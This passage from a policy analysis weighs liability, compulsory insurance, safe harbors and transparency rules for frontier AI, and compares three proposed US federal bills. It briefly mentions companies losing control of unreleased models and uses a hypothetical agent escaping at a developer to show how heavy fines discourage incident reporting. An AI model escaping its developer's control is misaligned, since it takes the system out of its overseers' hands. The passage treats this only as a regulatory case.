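Compulsory insurance could close the gap. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even, and it could offer a discount for better safeguards. But it would have no record of past AI disasters on which to base the price. If the chance could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the break-even premium could range from $100 million down to $100,000. Insurers might refuse cover, or charge so much that only the largest developers could afford it. Legislators could require less cover,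 which would be easier to buy but would leave part of the harm uncompensated.

Liability is becoming more popular again. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over California's SB 1047. But Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

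### Safe harbors for verified developers

Legislators could also offer developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for submitting to outside verification. Companies would then have a reason to let verifiers in without the state forcing them to.

A safe harbor will attract developers only if the liability it removes is serious. The developer in the insurance example expects to lose $1 million a year, so it wouldn't pay $2 million a year for verification just to avoid that loss.

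Full immunity for verified developers also shifts risk to victims, who may get no compensation if a lenient verifier approves a dangerous model that injures them. A narrower version would let courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care, but allow victims to prove otherwise. A developer that hid information from its verifier would lose the protection. This seems fairer than full immunity, though companies would find it less attractive because they could still end up in court.

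### Transparency with light penalties

The case for starting with disclosure, as California, New York and Illinois largely did, is that officials don't yet know which safety practices work. Published frameworks and incident reports would help them find out before they write detailed rules. The penalties can be light because a missing document is easy to spot. If publishing a framework costs $500,000 in staff time and a company that doesn't publish has a 90% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $900,000, so the company saves money by publishing.

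The coalition responds in its letter that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards, and that companies haven't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. California's investigation of OpenAI supports the second point, since the company told the state about far more incidents than it had disclosed publicly.

This calls for broader reporting duties, which are themselves transparency rules, as defenders of transparency could point out. But a false report is about as hard to detect as a skipped test, so even a law that only requires disclosure needs someone with enough access to check whether the disclosures are accurate.

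### The three federal bills

The table compares the bills. It takes the FRONTIER Act's enforcers and fines from the July version and lists the MONITOR Act powers that Hashim and colleagues describe.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Introduced in December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department; U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
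| Who assesses models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Sanctions | Emergency orders; up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order | Blocking dangerous models | Blocking dangerous models; civil penalties; liability to third parties |
| Prior approval | No | Yes, before release | Government tests and standards; the Secretary can block a release |
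| State laws | Stronger ones survive in the revised version | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

The SAFE draft has the strongest tools. It would let federal officials require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028.

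It is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, who led the original, isn't formally backing the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

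The biggest change since the summer concerns state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The narrower FRONTIER Act, from July, barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors were targeting laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Policy Gradients considered the bill unusually promising and noted that it generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

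Keeping stronger state laws may mean companies have to follow several sets of rules, but it also provides a useful backup for enforcement. If a federal office has too few staff or a president tells it to go easy on the industry, California can still bring a case.

### The case against heavier penalties

Compliance costs fall hardest on smaller companies. A $2 million annual audit would cost the smaller developer in the example 0.4% of its revenue and the larger one 0.004%. If the cost drives smaller developers out, the largest companies face less competition.

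Legislators usually deal with this by exempting smaller developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a yearly audit only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It needs an independent verifier only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The smaller developer in the example would need at most an audit. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, but the bill's summary includes no power to lower them. A company that learned to build dangerous models cheaply might therefore escape the stricter rules.

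Critics also doubt that regulators know enough to use large penalties well. Wrongly ordering a company to withdraw a model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive its customers of a useful product, while a mistaken $10,000 fine is only a nuisance.

The July FRONTIER Act did little to address this concern. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the longer draft had authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and higher salaries for technical experts. The July bill created an Under Secretary position but left out both the funding and the higher salaries. It also gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, which had just lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. These omissions are a good reason to fund the regulator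 before giving it broad powers, but they don't justify leaving companies to judge their own safety.

The hardest objection is that heavy penalties discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. Suppose an agent escapes at the smaller company because staff skipped a required test. If the company reports this, it has a 50% chance of a $15 million fine, for an expected penalty of $7.5 million. If it says nothing, it has a 5% chance of being found out and fined double that amount, $30 million, for an expected penalty of only $1.5 million.

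Making every fine ten times larger would strengthen the incentive to stay silent, because the extra expected cost of reporting would grow from $6 million to $60 million. Cutting the fine by 90% for companies that report promptly and fully would work better. Reporting would then cost an expected $750,000, half as much as silence. The law could deny the discount for deliberate or repeated violations, so that companies couldn't use it to reduce their fines for reckless conduct.

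Whistleblowers can also raise the expected cost of hiding an incident. If protecting them raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, hiding the escape would cost an expected $7.5 million, the same as reporting it without a discount. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report problems, but the summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no such protection.
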